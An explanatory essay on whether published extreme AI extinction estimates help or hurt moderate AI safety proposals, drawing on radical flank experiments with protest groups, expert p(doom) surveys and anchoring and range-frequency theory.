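# Radical flank effects of extreme AI doom estimates on moderate safety proposals

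## What a radical flank effect is

A radical flank effect occurs when the presence of more radical members in a social movement helps or hurts its moderate members. Sociologists developed the idea by studying the American civil rights movement, and scholars have described similar patterns among feminists, labour unions, and opponents of nuclear power and of abortion. The idea may also apply to people who worry about artificial intelligence. Some publish very high probabilities that AI will cause human extinction, while others ask for limited measures such as testing, disclosure and incident reporting.

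Nate Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley. He puts the probability of human extinction at "at least 95%" if current trends continue, according to *AI poses 95% risk of human extinction, expert says* (2025), a news item that relays a report in The Times. He also wants an international ban on research toward superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, and argues for it in the Future of Life Institute podcast episode *Why Building Superintelligence Means Human Extinction (with Nate Soares)* (2025). Suppose a campaigner asks a legislator only for a law that makes companies test their AI models. Soares's estimate could help or hurt the campaigner's case.

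A radical flank effect is a gain or loss for moderates caused by the presence of radicals. A legislator who has just heard a demand for a worldwide ban may find a testing law modest by comparison and agree to it, which would be a positive radical flank effect. The legislator may instead decide that everyone who talks about AI risk is a crank and cancel a meeting with the moderates, which would be a negative one. Chenoweth and Schock (2017), who study nonviolent campaigns, describe negative effects as radicals undermining the position of moderates.

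The word "causes" makes these definitions hard to apply. A frightening interview may have had no effect on a testing law that passes a month later. To tell, we would need to know how the law would have fared if the radicals had kept quiet, which nobody can observe directly.

### Who counts as radical

Jo Freeman used the term "radical flank" in her 1975 book *The Politics of Women's Liberation* to describe revolutionary women's groups, next to which other feminist organisations could look respectable. The sociologist Herbert Haines coined "radical flank effect" and made the first systematic study of it in the 1980s. He found that moderate black organisations received more money as the radical black movement grew.

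Haines's encyclopedia entry *Radical Flank Effects* describes a process involving radicals, moderates, and third parties outside the movement. An actor counts as more or less radical depending on how much legitimacy the relevant outside audiences grant to its objectives, rhetoric and tactics. A radical flank is therefore the part of a movement that outsiders see as more extreme than the rest, and moderates are the actors in the same movement whose aims, words and methods those outsiders find more acceptable, regardless of who is right.

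So the same person can be a radical to one audience and a moderate to another, and what counts as radical changes over time. Sandle (November 2026) reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers surveyed favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI, the most capable systems, so a call to slow down would hardly seem radical to an audience of such researchers.

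Some people in AI safety dislike the labels. When the researcher Buck Shlegeris published an argument for working as a moderate, readers on the forum LessWrong objected that "radical" implies that the person has overestimated the risk. They reasoned that if everybody agreed AI was about to kill them, few would think stopping it was radical, however much political upheaval that required. One reader suggested more specific names, such as "marginalists" and "reformers".

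The objection is right about ordinary English, and Haines's definition answers only part of it. The definition depends on what an audience thinks, and audiences can be wrong, so the person on the flank may be the one who has judged the risk correctly. But the word keeps its connotation outside academic discussion, and people in this debate already call each other names. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) describes an online argument that has begun to turn tribal, with "doomer" and "accelerationist" used as insults.

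### Tactics, aims and beliefs

A group can be radical in its tactics, its demands, or its beliefs and rhetoric. *The Radical Flank* (Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, 2024) takes this distinction from Chenoweth and Schock and groups openness to compromise with beliefs and rhetoric. A group can be radical in one of these ways and moderate in another. One of the paper's experiments used a fictional student group whose demand was modest but whose tactics were violent. It harassed passers-by and injured a security guard in a dispute over a university's plan to serve fewer green products at catered events.

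An extreme estimate of AI risk is radical in belief, and publishing one doesn't block roads or damage property. Much of the research on radical flanks, however, concerns tactics, often violent ones. Dasch and colleagues, for example, explicitly defined the radical flank by its methods in both of their experiments. Extreme words may have different effects. Chenoweth and Schock cite a 2005 study by Rohlinger of the American anti-abortion movement, in which moderate organisations could benefit from the extreme rhetoric of more rigid ones, but had to distance themselves once extreme organisations turned to violence. This study covers only one movement, and rhetoric about abortion is very different from a probability estimate, but it suggests caution in applying results about sabotage to an interview in which somebody puts the risk at 95%.

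### What the p(doom) figures mean

People in the AI field call such a percentage a p(doom), meaning a person's stated probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Scribner (2026) points out in *Here's how AI could kill us all* that some people mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society.

Estimates also vary in their time limits, which are easily misreported. In September 2026 the head of alignment science at Anthropic, an AI company, wrote that he put the chance of AI killing all humans above 10% "within the next decade". In *Stop trusting the extinction math*, Shendruk (2026) quotes him to argue that putting a number on a guess gives it unearned authority. A few lines later she gives his deadline as 2030, about six years too early.

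Many figures also carry a condition. Soares wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) with Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of MIRI. Its thesis, which Ethics Unwrapped, a University of Texas website, quotes, begins with an "if": if any company or group builds a superintelligence with anything remotely like current techniques, everyone dies. To get from there to a plain probability of doom, one has to multiply:

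P(doom) = P(built) × P(doom if built) + P(not built) × P(doom if not built)

Someone who accepts a 95% chance of "doom if built", but sees a 50% chance that a treaty will prevent the building, has an overall estimate of about 48%, leaving aside other dangers from AI. That person could truthfully give a journalist either number. Soares's 95% is also conditional, since it assumes that current trends continue, and it is partly an argument for changing them.

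Yudkowsky's estimate is higher than his co-author's. He told a New York Times reporter that there was a 99.5% chance that AI would kill him, according to the profile *A.I.'s Prophet of Doom Wants to Shut It All Down* (2025). *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists his estimate as more than 95%. Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety scientist, is usually credited with the highest estimate, which Field gives as 99%, *The AI Risk Spectrum* as 99.9% and Scribner as 99.99%. The implied chance of avoiding doom therefore ranges from one in a hundred to one in ten thousand.

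Below this group, the estimates vary widely. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 and started a nonprofit to warn about AI, gives about 80%, according to Alexander's *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026). *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists the researcher Paul Christiano at 46% and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award for his part in inventing deep learning, at 20%. Scribner reports 10–25% for Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, around 20% for Elon Musk, and 10–20% for Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the award with Bengio. Hinton added that anyone who gives such a number is reporting a gut feeling. Yann LeCun, the third winner, is last on the *AI Risk Spectrum* list, at under 0.01%.

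The best evidence on what AI researchers at large think comes from surveys, since famous people with striking opinions are a poor sample of experts. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed authors at leading AI conferences since 2016. In its 2023 round, 1,321 researchers answered a question about the probability that AI advances would cause human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, figures that *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) repeats. A minority of very high answers pulled up the mean. AI Impacts tried four wordings that year, and Grace reports in its *FAQ* that the median was 5% for three of them and 10% for the fourth.

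The newest round dates from 2024, though AI Impacts published it only in 2026, as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Alexander reports that over half of the researchers gave extinction or similar disempowerment at least a 10% chance, so the median was at least 10%. The median may have risen by less than this apparent doubling. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, found that the share giving 10% or more in 2023 already ranged from 38% to 51% depending on the question's wording, and Alexander does not break down the 2024 figure by wording.

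On either reading, typical AI researchers take the possibility of extinction seriously but put its probability far below 95%. Field got similar results from a smaller survey of 111 experts, about a tenth of the people he wrote to. Some 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks. The two shares add up to 120%, so at least roughly a fifth of the experts must have held both views.

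An estimate of 90% or more is extreme in the sense that it is far above what most experts give, but not every audience will see it that way. Before a public event on AI risk at Harvard, audience members answered a question close to the one AI Impacts had used, and the median response was the 40–60% range. These people had chosen to spend an evening on the subject, and 95% would have sounded high to them but hardly outlandish.

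Estimates for smaller AI disasters should be kept separate from p(doom), even when the percentages are large. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a mid-2026 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median superforecaster (a person with an unusually good record of predictions) gave 70%.

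### Estimates and policies come apart

People with higher estimates of AI doom often want more drastic policies, but not always. Someone who thinks doom is likely may also think a ban is unattainable, and so settle for what legislators will pass. Others may think doom is unlikely and still want to stop AI development because the stakes are so large. A 5% chance of losing eight billion people is an expected loss of 400 million lives.

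The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, for example, calls for making the reduction of extinction risk from AI a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed it. Dan Hendrycks, who co-founded the center, has a published p(doom) above 80%.

| | Drastic aims: stop or ban | Limited aims: development continues |
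|---|---|---|
| **High p(doom), 80% or more** | Nate Soares: at least 95% (*AI poses 95% risk of human extinction, expert says*); wants an international ban on research toward superintelligence (Future of Life Institute) | Dan Hendrycks: above 80% (*The AI Risk Spectrum*); his organisation's statement asks for priority, with no ban (Center for AI Safety) |
| **Lower p(doom), 25% or less** | AI researchers as a group: median 5% in 2023 (*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*); in a 2026 survey more than half favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI (Sandle) | Dario Amodei: 10–25% (Scribner); calls for coordination to slow AI progress (Alexander) |

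Two of these placements are rough. The center's statement is so short that it is compatible with almost any policy, including a ban, and Hendrycks may want more than it states. The researchers in the lower left cell come from two different surveys, and "slowing or stopping" includes people who favor only slowing.

Soares combines an extreme estimate of doom (95%) with an extreme policy proposal (a ban), which makes his influence hard to measure. If a legislator warms to a testing law after hearing him, the cause could be the estimate, the ban, or both. Only a comparison that varies the estimate and holds the policy fixed could separate their effects.

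### Help with what?

"Help" and "hurt" also need an object. Dasch and colleagues blame part of the conflict in the literature on the fact that researchers have measured different things. For AI safety there are at least four:

- **Support for a moderate group.** People like the organisation that asks for testing, feel close to it, or would join it.
- **Support for a moderate policy.** People favour a testing law, whoever proposes it.
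- **Funding.** Donors give moderate organisations more money, or less.
- **Action by officials.** Legislators pass the law, regulators enforce it, or governments sign an agreement.

Funding, public opinion and legislation can move in different directions. A donor may give to the reasonable-sounding group because the alarming one exists, while the public grows tired of the subject. Voters may favour a testing law that a committee chairman then blocks. Dasch and colleagues measured whether people intended to join protests, give money or share posts, and people can do all of that without any law changing.

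## How contrast with radicals can help moderates

The usual explanation of a positive radical flank effect is contrast, in which people judge something as further from a salient example than they otherwise would. In assimilation, the opposite effect, they judge it as closer. A legislator who has just heard a demand for a worldwide ban may see a testing law as mild (contrast) or as a first step towards the ban (assimilation).

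*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) breaks the contrast explanation into steps. First, people see a radical group, which makes the moderate group in the same movement look less extreme than it would have on its own. Since most people think of themselves as reasonable, they feel more similar to a group that looks reasonable. Psychologists call this feeling of similarity or belonging "identification". Finally, people support the groups they identify with. Under assimilation, the radicals would instead make the moderates look more extreme, and the moderates would lose identification and support.

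A newspaper interview in which Nate Soares puts the risk of extinction from AI at 95% might eventually lead a reader to sign a petition for incident reporting. The studies in this section concern animal rights, food, fracking and climate change, not AI.

### Experiments on animal rights and climate groups

Simpson and his co-authors ran two online experiments with a total of 2,772 people. Participants read about two groups in the same movement, one after the other. The description of the first group varied between participants, but everyone read the same description of the second, moderate group. Any difference in opinions of the moderate group beyond chance therefore had to come from what participants had read about the first group.

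Real radical groups usually combine radical tactics with radical demands, so the researchers varied the first group's tactics and agenda separately, which earlier research had not tried to do. Each participant read about one of the four resulting versions of the group.

The animal rights experiment had 1,116 participants, recruited as an equal mix of Republicans, Democrats and Independents. They first read about a group with either a moderate or a radical agenda. The moderate agenda was better conditions on factory farms and less meat-eating, and the radical one was an end to consuming animals and animal products. The group either held peaceful marches and teach-ins, or blocked traffic, doused streets and delivery trucks with the blood and entrails of slaughtered animals, and sometimes advocated violence against farmers. Everyone then read about a second group, People Against Cruelty to Animals,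 whose members sing, chant and give speeches outside factory farms.

In the climate experiment, which had 1,656 participants, the first group wanted either to phase out fossil fuels in cars and buildings over 15 years or to end all fossil fuel use within one year. Its members either marched and taught, or damaged the property of fossil fuel companies and threw stones and bottles at their employees' cars. The moderate group, Global Warming Warning, lobbied governments, sponsored petitions, demonstrated peacefully and educated the public about climate science. The researchers preregistered hypotheses of both a positive and a negative flank effect.

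Radical tactics by the first group helped the moderates in both experiments. In the climate study, support for Global Warming Warning was 69.31 on a 100-point scale when the other group was peaceful and 73.15 when it threw stones. Dividing the difference by the standard deviation, which measures how widely people's answers varied, gives an effect that one can compare across studies:

(73.15 − 69.31) / 27.8 ≈ 0.14

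This effect is small. A randomly chosen person who had read about the stone-throwers would be more supportive than a randomly chosen person from the other condition about 54% of the time, compared with 50% if tactics made no difference. The standardised effect was the same in the animal rights study, with a rise from 5.01 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale. People's stated willingness to attend a Global Warming Warning event or sign its petition rose by a similar amount, from 48.88 to 53.13.

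The effect did not depend on political party. Republicans liked the moderate groups less than Democrats did, but radical tactics shifted both parties' views of those groups in the same direction. Radical tactics also did not lower people's support for climate policies or their willingness to eat less meat.

### Tactics and agendas

The first group's agenda made almost no difference to support for the moderates. In the climate experiment, people who had read about the one-year deadline supported Global Warming Warning about half a point more than people who had read about the 15-year one, which is well within chance (p = 0.71). Mean support for the moderate group in each condition was as follows:

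| Tactics and agenda of the other group | Animal rights (7-point scale) | Climate (100-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate tactics, moderate agenda | 4.90 | 68.44 |
| Moderate tactics, radical agenda | 5.12 | 70.19 |
| Radical tactics, moderate agenda | 5.32 | 73.52 |
| Radical tactics, radical agenda | 5.17 | 72.80 |

In the animal rights study, people identified more with the moderates after reading about a group with a radical agenda, abolishing all animal products (about 4.40, against 4.13). This effect was roughly three-quarters as large as the effect of tactics on the same measure. The radical group's agenda also changed how much support people thought the moderates' agenda had among others. But neither change came with higher overall support, and in the larger climate experiment, the agenda had no significant effect on any opinion of the moderates.

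This matters for AI because an extreme doom estimate resembles an agenda more than a tactic. But the agendas in the experiments were sets of demands, and an estimate is a prediction. Neither experiment varied how much danger a group believed in while keeping its demands and methods fixed. If beliefs work the way agendas did, an extreme estimate would do little to raise support for moderates through contrast, though it might still affect how people judge other estimates.

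People who publish extreme estimates are most like the group with moderate tactics and a radical agenda. Support for the moderates was higher alongside that group than alongside an entirely moderate one, by 0.22 points in the animal rights study and 1.75 points in the climate study (standardised effects of about 0.13 and 0.06). Each condition had only around 280 people in one experiment and 410 in the other, so either difference could easily be chance.

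Simpson and colleagues suspect that tactics matter more than agendas because people give more weight to what a group does, such as smashing a window, than to its stated agenda, which groups often write to make themselves look good. Another possible reason is that the public seldom learns what radicals want. Just Stop Oil, a British group that blocked roads and threw soup at a Van Gogh, had one main demand, an end to new oil, gas and coal projects. *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil's civil disobedience* (Berglund, Davis and Finnerty, 2026) reports a July 2023 survey of 250 people in which 83% had heard of the group, but only 17 people could describe the demand reasonably accurately. The public is more likely to learn an extreme AI doom estimate, because the number is usually in the headline.

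The finding about agendas is tentative. The half-point agenda effect has a margin of error of about 2.7 points either way, so the experiment could have missed a real effect of two or three points. The stone-throwing was also a stronger treatment than the one-year deadline. It raised the first group's rating for radical tactics by 46 points, while the deadline raised its rating for a radical agenda by only 26. If contrast grows in proportion to how radical people think the other group is, the agenda should have added about two points of support, which the experiment could not have distinguished from half a point.

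Participants did notice the agendas. In the animal rights study, the radical agenda reduced support for the radical group by about 1.9 points, twice as much as the radical tactics did. People strongly disliked the idea of abolishing animal products, yet the moderates gained hardly any support from the comparison. Taking the two experiments together, the difference between the effects of tactics and agendas is probably real. The climate experiment alone doesn't establish it, since the difference there was 3.3 points with a margin of error of about 3.8.

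### The steps in between

Each step of the proposed chain occurred in the climate experiment. After reading about radical tactics, people rated both the moderates' tactics (14.94, down from 19.14) and their agenda (19.05, down from 23.15) as less radical. They also identified more with the moderates (59.02, up from 53.78).

It is harder to show that one step caused the next, because the researchers controlled only what people read about the first group and measured everything else. A participant may say she feels similar to Global Warming Warning because she already supports it. Simpson and colleagues acknowledge this, and cite earlier research that found influence in both directions, with a stronger effect of identification on support. Their statistical model attributes between about 0.6 and 1.9 points of the gain in support to the complete chain, from looking less radical through identification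 to support, but this estimate depends on the assumed causal order being correct.

Radical tactics may also have helped the moderates by making them seem more popular. People who had read about radical tactics thought that others were more supportive of the moderates, and this belief statistically accounted for at least 5.5 points of support. That is more than the whole gain of 3.8, so something else must have lowered support at the same time. The researchers interpret this as partial assimilation, meaning that some of the radicals' bad reputation spread to the moderates but other effects outweighed it.

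The design also favoured contrast, as the paper notes, because participants read about the two groups in quick succession. With more time in between, people might carry their impression of the radicals over to the moderates. For example, a legislator might read an alarming interview in March and, by the time they meet a campaigner for a testing law in June, could retain only a vague sense that AI safety people are odd.

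### Catering protests and fracking

Dasch and colleagues designed and ran their two experiments before Simpson's results came out, so theirs is an independent test. Participants read a fake newspaper article about two protest groups. Some read about a peaceful group alongside a violent one, and others read the same words about the peaceful group alongside a second peaceful group. (A third version, in which both groups were violent, let the researchers see how the radicals' own support changed.)

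In the British experiment, on the university catering dispute, support for the moderates rose from 3.36 to 4.12 on a seven-point scale. The standardised effect was 0.50, more than three times the size of Simpson's. Identification also rose, by 0.31, and statistically accounted for part of the gain in support.

The American experiment used a campaign against fracking in Uintah County, in which the radicals rioted, vandalised the mayor's house and destroyed equipment. Support for the moderates rose from 3.56 to 3.83, an effect of 0.16 that was not statistically significant. That effect is about the size Simpson found, and the sample was small, so the result is not a failure to replicate Simpson. The comparison involved only 305 people, enough to reliably detect an effect of about 0.3 or more. Reliably detecting an effect of 0.14 would take around 1,600.

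Support for the radicals did change significantly in the American study. It was lower when they appeared next to a peaceful group (1.91) than next to another violent one (2.70), so contrast can evidently hurt radicals as well as help moderates. Support for the moderates rose by about half a point among Americans who sympathised with environmental causes and barely moved among those who did not. The difference between the two audiences was not significant (p = 0.11), so this is at most a hint that the effect depends on sympathy.

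Neither experiment supports the idea that radicals make moderates look less extreme. British participants rated the peaceful group as slightly more extreme when it appeared beside a violent one (2.32, up from 2.08), and American participants rated it about the same either way. The peaceful group's ratings were already near the bottom of the scale, so they had little room to fall. Support for the British moderates nevertheless rose by half a standard deviation, even though they did not seem less extreme. Dasch and colleagues explain identification differently, through people's tendency to sort others into "us" and "them". When a violent group is "them", an observer may feel closer to the peaceful group without changing her mind about how extreme it is.

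### Just Stop Oil and Friends of the Earth

These experiments all used fictional or unfamiliar groups, but a British survey tested the same idea with real ones. From 7 to 11 November 2022, Just Stop Oil blockaded the M25, the motorway around London. For *Just Stop Oil November 2022 Polling* (Ozden and Ostarek, 2023), the polling company YouGov questioned a nationally representative sample of 1,741 people on 4 November and 1,415 of them again from 14 to 21 November. The researchers had predicted that people would identify more with Friends of the Earth, a much more conventional environmental organisation, and support it more.

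Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues reported in *Radical climate protests linked to increases in public support for moderate organizations* (2024) that the share of people who supported Friends of the Earth rose from 50.3% to 52.9%, a net change equivalent to about 37 of the 1,415 respondents. The team later described the finding in causal terms in Big Issue, writing that support for Friends of the Earth became likelier once people knew about one of Just Stop Oil's protests.

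The survey is only weak evidence that the blockade caused the gains. It had no comparison group of people who lived through the same fortnight without a blockade, and much else happened in that fortnight, including the COP27 climate summit in Egypt. The researchers linked the gains to increased awareness of Just Stop Oil, which is better evidence than a before-and-after comparison alone. But people whose awareness of the group increased were probably following the news more closely, and would have seen more about climate change in general. Asking people about Friends of the Earth a second time may also change their answers. Berglund and colleagues describe the support from surveys around real events as very small, and write that "the jury is still out" on flank effects.

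The survey's strength is that people gave their second answers three to ten days after the blockade ended. If the protest did cause the rise, the effect of contrast can last longer than the few minutes of an online experiment.

### Studies from 2025 and 2026

The most serious contrary evidence comes from a preregistered experiment on a representative sample of 8,001 French citizens. In *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement*, Fuller and colleagues (2025) tested reactions to a peaceful march, the occupation of an office building, a blockade of public transport, and damage to infrastructure. They found no evidence that extreme tactics raised support for a more moderate climate group. The extreme protests also reduced people's willingness to join the climate movement and their support for policies such as a carbon tax on fossil fuel companies, with larger reductions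 for more extreme protests.

Sample size doesn't explain this result. If the researchers divided participants evenly among the four protests and a control condition, each group had about 1,600 people. That is enough to detect an effect of about 0.1, so the study should have detected an effect the size of Simpson's.

Studies also disagree about the damage to policy support, which is separate from the missing flank effect. Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff's *The activist's dilemma* (2020) found similar damage to the cause in five of six studies, whereas Simpson found none. Anthropocene Magazine's *the backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) reports on a newer experiment in which extreme protests made people more concerned about climate change than moderate protests did. Support fell only for the activists who used the disruptive tactics.

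*They're going too far*, an Austrian experiment with 1,407 people, found that the presence of radicals increased support for a moderate climate group only when the moderates actively distanced themselves from the radicals' actions rather than endorsing them. Moderates who distanced themselves looked less radical, and people identified with them more, which matches the causal chain Simpson proposed.

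Mayrhofer, Fassnacht and colleagues (2026) studied several years of German news in *Radical climate protests shaped portrayals of moderate activists and reader attitudes*. Their moderate group was Fridays for Future, the school strike movement, and their radical group was Last Generation, which blocked roads. They used a language model to rate how favourable 2,376 articles and 225,121 reader comments were, after checking its ratings against those of human coders. They then asked whether views of Fridays for Future were more favourable after coverage of Last Generation than after coverage of Fridays for Future itself.

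Over 30-day periods, for every ten extra articles, the odds of a more favourable stance towards Fridays for Future in the news were 20% higher after coverage of the more radical Last Generation than after coverage of Fridays for Future itself. This difference arose because articles became less favourable after stories about Fridays for Future, perhaps because journalists were getting tired of it. They did not become more favourable after stories about Last Generation, so calling the result a "positive flank effect" overstates it.

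The effect on readers' comments depended on the news site's politics. On a left-leaning site, ten more articles about Last Generation raised the odds of a favourable comment about Fridays for Future by 7%, while on a right-leaning site they lowered the odds by 5%. Even on the left-leaning site, the gain did not last. Comments there became friendlier to Fridays for Future as coverage accumulated over the long run, but only half as fast with coverage of Last Generation (7% per hundred articles) as with coverage of Fridays for Future (14%). The comments came from just two websites, and people who comment on news articles are not typical readers, so these figures are weak evidence about the German public as a whole.

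Direct replications are scarcer. Kane (2025), in *Replication of The Radical Flank*, set out to repeat the British catering experiment with around 130 people. A sample that size has a good chance of finding an effect of 0.50 again, but is far too small to reliably detect one of 0.14.

### Why the results differ

Contrast and assimilation can happen in the same person at the same time, and a study measures their net effect. The total effect in Simpson's climate data was positive but included a negative one. The French result could therefore arise even if some people found the moderates more reasonable by comparison, because enough people may have held the vandalism against the whole movement to cancel the gain.

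The balance probably depends on how separate the two groups appear. In the American fracking study, the article mentioned that the groups had split from a single movement over tactics. The British article mentioned no shared past, and the moderates gained much more. Dasch and colleagues suggest this as one possible reason for the different results, although the studies also differed in country, issue and kind of violence. The Austrian finding is consistent with this explanation. It can't be the full explanation, because Simpson's moderates gained support without criticizing the radicals, though they did have a different name and a separate description.

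The audience also matters, though how is less clear. The German comments moved in opposite directions on the left and the right, and the American gain appeared among sympathisers, but Simpson found no difference between Republicans and Democrats. These results may differ because an online experiment gives everyone the same neutral description of the moderates, while readers of a right-leaning newspaper have already read years of hostile coverage of them.

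The severity of the radicals' tactics explains these results poorly. A review by Chamberlain and Madsen (2025), summarised in Climate Matters' *Study of the month*, found that radicals can strengthen or weaken moderates, and that the negative effects were associated with violence in particular. Yet the largest gain for moderates in any of these experiments came from the British study, in which the radicals harassed passers-by and injured a security guard.

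If contrast helps moderates only when people see them as separate from the radicals, it may help less in AI safety. The studies above all presented two groups with different names, but in AI safety the same person can hold an extreme estimate and make a moderate request. Dan Hendrycks, for example, has a p(doom) above 80%, but his organisation's statement does not ask for a ban. A legislator who knows both facts has no second group to compare him with, and may judge the request by his estimate.

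## How a very high probability changes judgements of lower ones

Suppose a reader learns from one article that Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 99%, the figure Field gives, and from the next that another researcher puts it at 10%. The 99% could raise the reader's own estimate, an effect psychologists call anchoring. It could also make the 10% seem mild by contrast, as can happen with protest groups.

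People often confuse anchoring with contrast because both begin with a high number, but they affect a campaign for a testing law differently. Anchoring makes the listener think catastrophe is more likely. Contrast makes the moderate speaker sound more sensible, but it may also make a 10% risk sound small, so a legislator could find the speaker reasonable and still see no need for a law.

### Anchoring

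In the classic experiment, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1974, people watched a wheel of fortune stop at a number between 0 and 100. They said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, and then estimated the percentage. *Are quality assessments in science affected by anchoring effects?* recounts that the median estimate was 25 among people who saw a 10 and 45 among people who saw a 65, even though the number had no bearing on the question. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect, according to the essay *Anchoring and Adjustment*.

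Anchoring has held up well in later research, at least when the anchor carries some information. *Investigating Variation in Replicability* (Klein, Ratliff and colleagues, 2014) repeated four estimation questions from a 1995 study with 36 separate samples. All four questions showed significant anchoring in every sample, with standardised effects from about 1.2 to 2.4, compared with 0.14 for radical tactics in Simpson's experiments. The anchors were true statements. For example, participants told that Chicago has more than 200,000 people guessed about 1 million on average, while those told that it has fewer than 5 million guessed about 3 million.

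*Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of 2,601 results, found an average effect of 0.825. At that size, a random person who saw a high anchor would give a higher estimate than a random person who saw a low one about 72% of the time. But the effect was smaller or absent when the anchor was a random number, or one that people merely happened to see.

Random anchors can have weak effects. *Conducting Online Behavioral Research Using Crowdsourcing Services in Japan* retested the African countries question with participants' phone numbers as anchors. Students' estimates rose slightly with their phone numbers (β = 0.17), but paid online workers' estimates showed no significant relationship. About 9% of the workers gave the exact number an internet search would have returned, so some had probably looked it up.

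An expert's published estimate should influence readers more than a phone number does, but part of that influence would be ordinary persuasion. A reader who thinks Yampolskiy knows a lot about AI has a reason to move towards his figure, much as a patient has a reason to trust a doctor's prognosis, so a rise in the reader's estimate doesn't by itself show bias.

A weighted average is a simple way to model either kind of influence:

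new estimate = (1 − w) × own estimate + w × published estimate

If a listener starts at 5% and gives a weight of 0.1 to a published estimate of 99%, the result is

0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 99% = 14.4%

The weight of 0.1 is only an illustration. In the wheel experiment the equivalent weight was 20/55, or about 0.36, but few people have firm opinions about the membership of the United Nations. Someone who has already thought about AI would presumably give a stranger's number less weight.

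In this model, an extreme estimate gains little over a high one. A published 90% would have moved the same listener's estimate to 13.5%, less than a percentage point below the result for 99%.

*Extremeness Aversion Is a Cause of Anchoring* (2018) describes two leading theories of why anchors work. In one, people start at the anchor and adjust only until they reach a value that seems plausible, so they stop too soon. In the other, called scale distortion, anchoring comes from contrast. *Anchoring without scale distortion*, which challenges this second theory, illustrates it with the Eiffel Tower. After people think about 800 metres, lower heights would seem small, so they would give a larger number to the same mental picture of the tower.

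If scale distortion is right, a reader who has just seen 99% might answer 15% instead of 5% without thinking AI is any more dangerous. The survey result could then be mistaken for a gain for people who want AI regulation.

### Contrast between estimates

The psychologist Allen Parducci's range-frequency theory gives a rule for how extreme a number seems next to others. Judged extremity is an average of two scores, each between 0 and 1. The range score measures how far a value is from the lowest value to the highest, and the rank score measures what share of the other values are below it:

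range score = (value − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

rank score = (number of lower values) / (number of values − 1)

The rank score (Parducci's "frequency" part) accounts for people spreading out their ratings where values are crowded. *How many calories were in those hamburgers again?* describes the usual finding that when a set has many small values and a few large ones, people's ratings differ more among the small values than among the large ones.

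Suppose a listener has heard estimates of 1%, 5% and 10%. The 10% estimate is the highest, so its range and rank scores are both 1. If the listener then hears an estimate of 99%, the range score of the 10% estimate falls to 9/98, or about 0.09, and its rank score falls to 2/3. With equal weights on the two scores, its judged extremity falls from 1 to about 0.38.

| Estimate | Judged extremity among 1%, 5% and 10% | Judged extremity once 99% joins |
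|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | 0 |
| 5% | 0.47 | 0.19 |
| 10% | 1.00 | 0.38 |
| 99% | – | 1.00 |

The equal weights are an assumption, chosen to make the arithmetic easy. If the highest estimate were 50% instead of 99%, the score of the 10% would still fall to 0.43, most of the way to the 0.38 it gets with the 99%. Adding a second alarming speaker, at 95%, would lower the score more than making the first one more extreme, to about 0.30, because it also lowers the rank score of the 10%.

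The example probably overstates the contrast, because people know that percentages run from 0 to 100. A listener who already has the whole scale in mind would give the 10% a range score of 0.1 from the start. Its judged extremity would then fall from 0.55 to 0.38 when the 99% appears, a much smaller fall than one from 1.00.

### Estimates too high to believe

Both effects may fail if the listener finds the high number absurd. According to Muzafer Sherif and Carl Hovland's social judgement theory, from 1961, people have a latitude of acceptance, the range of positions they find tolerable, and a latitude of rejection, the range they find objectionable. A claim inside or just outside the latitude of acceptance seems closer to the listener's own view than it is, and can pull that view towards it. A claim deep in the latitude of rejection seems further away than it is, and may have no influence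 or push the listener in the opposite direction.

A listener who starts at 5% and will consider anything up to 30% might therefore move towards an estimate of 25% but ignore one of 99%. In the averaging formula, w would shrink as the published figure became harder to accept, and could turn negative. A weight of −0.02 on the 99% would lower the listener's estimate from 5% to about 3%.

Research on anchoring gives some reason to doubt this prediction. Fritz Strack and Thomas Mussweiler asked people in what year Einstein first visited the United States, and found that even absurd anchors such as 1215 and 1992 moved the answers. According to Simply Psychology's *Anchoring Bias & Adjustment Heuristic*, they explained this by proposing that testing whether an anchor is correct brings to mind evidence that fits it. A person who seriously asks whether the risk from AI could be 99% has to think of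 ways AI might kill everyone, and may remember them after rejecting the number.

But hardly anyone has a stake in a question about Einstein's travels, and an anchor like the year 1215 isn't used to promote a policy. An extreme estimate of AI risk comes from a known person who usually wants something. *Anchoring Revisited* explains that participants in anchoring studies also generally have to compare the true value with the anchor before they give their own estimate. Someone who skims a headline makes no such comparison, and would be closer to the people in the meta-analysis who just happened to see a number.

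People who know more about a subject also seem to be less affected by anchors. *50 Years of Anchoring*, an earlier version of the meta-analysis, includes a preregistered study of 1,968 people in which the strength of anchoring depended on how extreme the anchor was and how much people knew about the subject.

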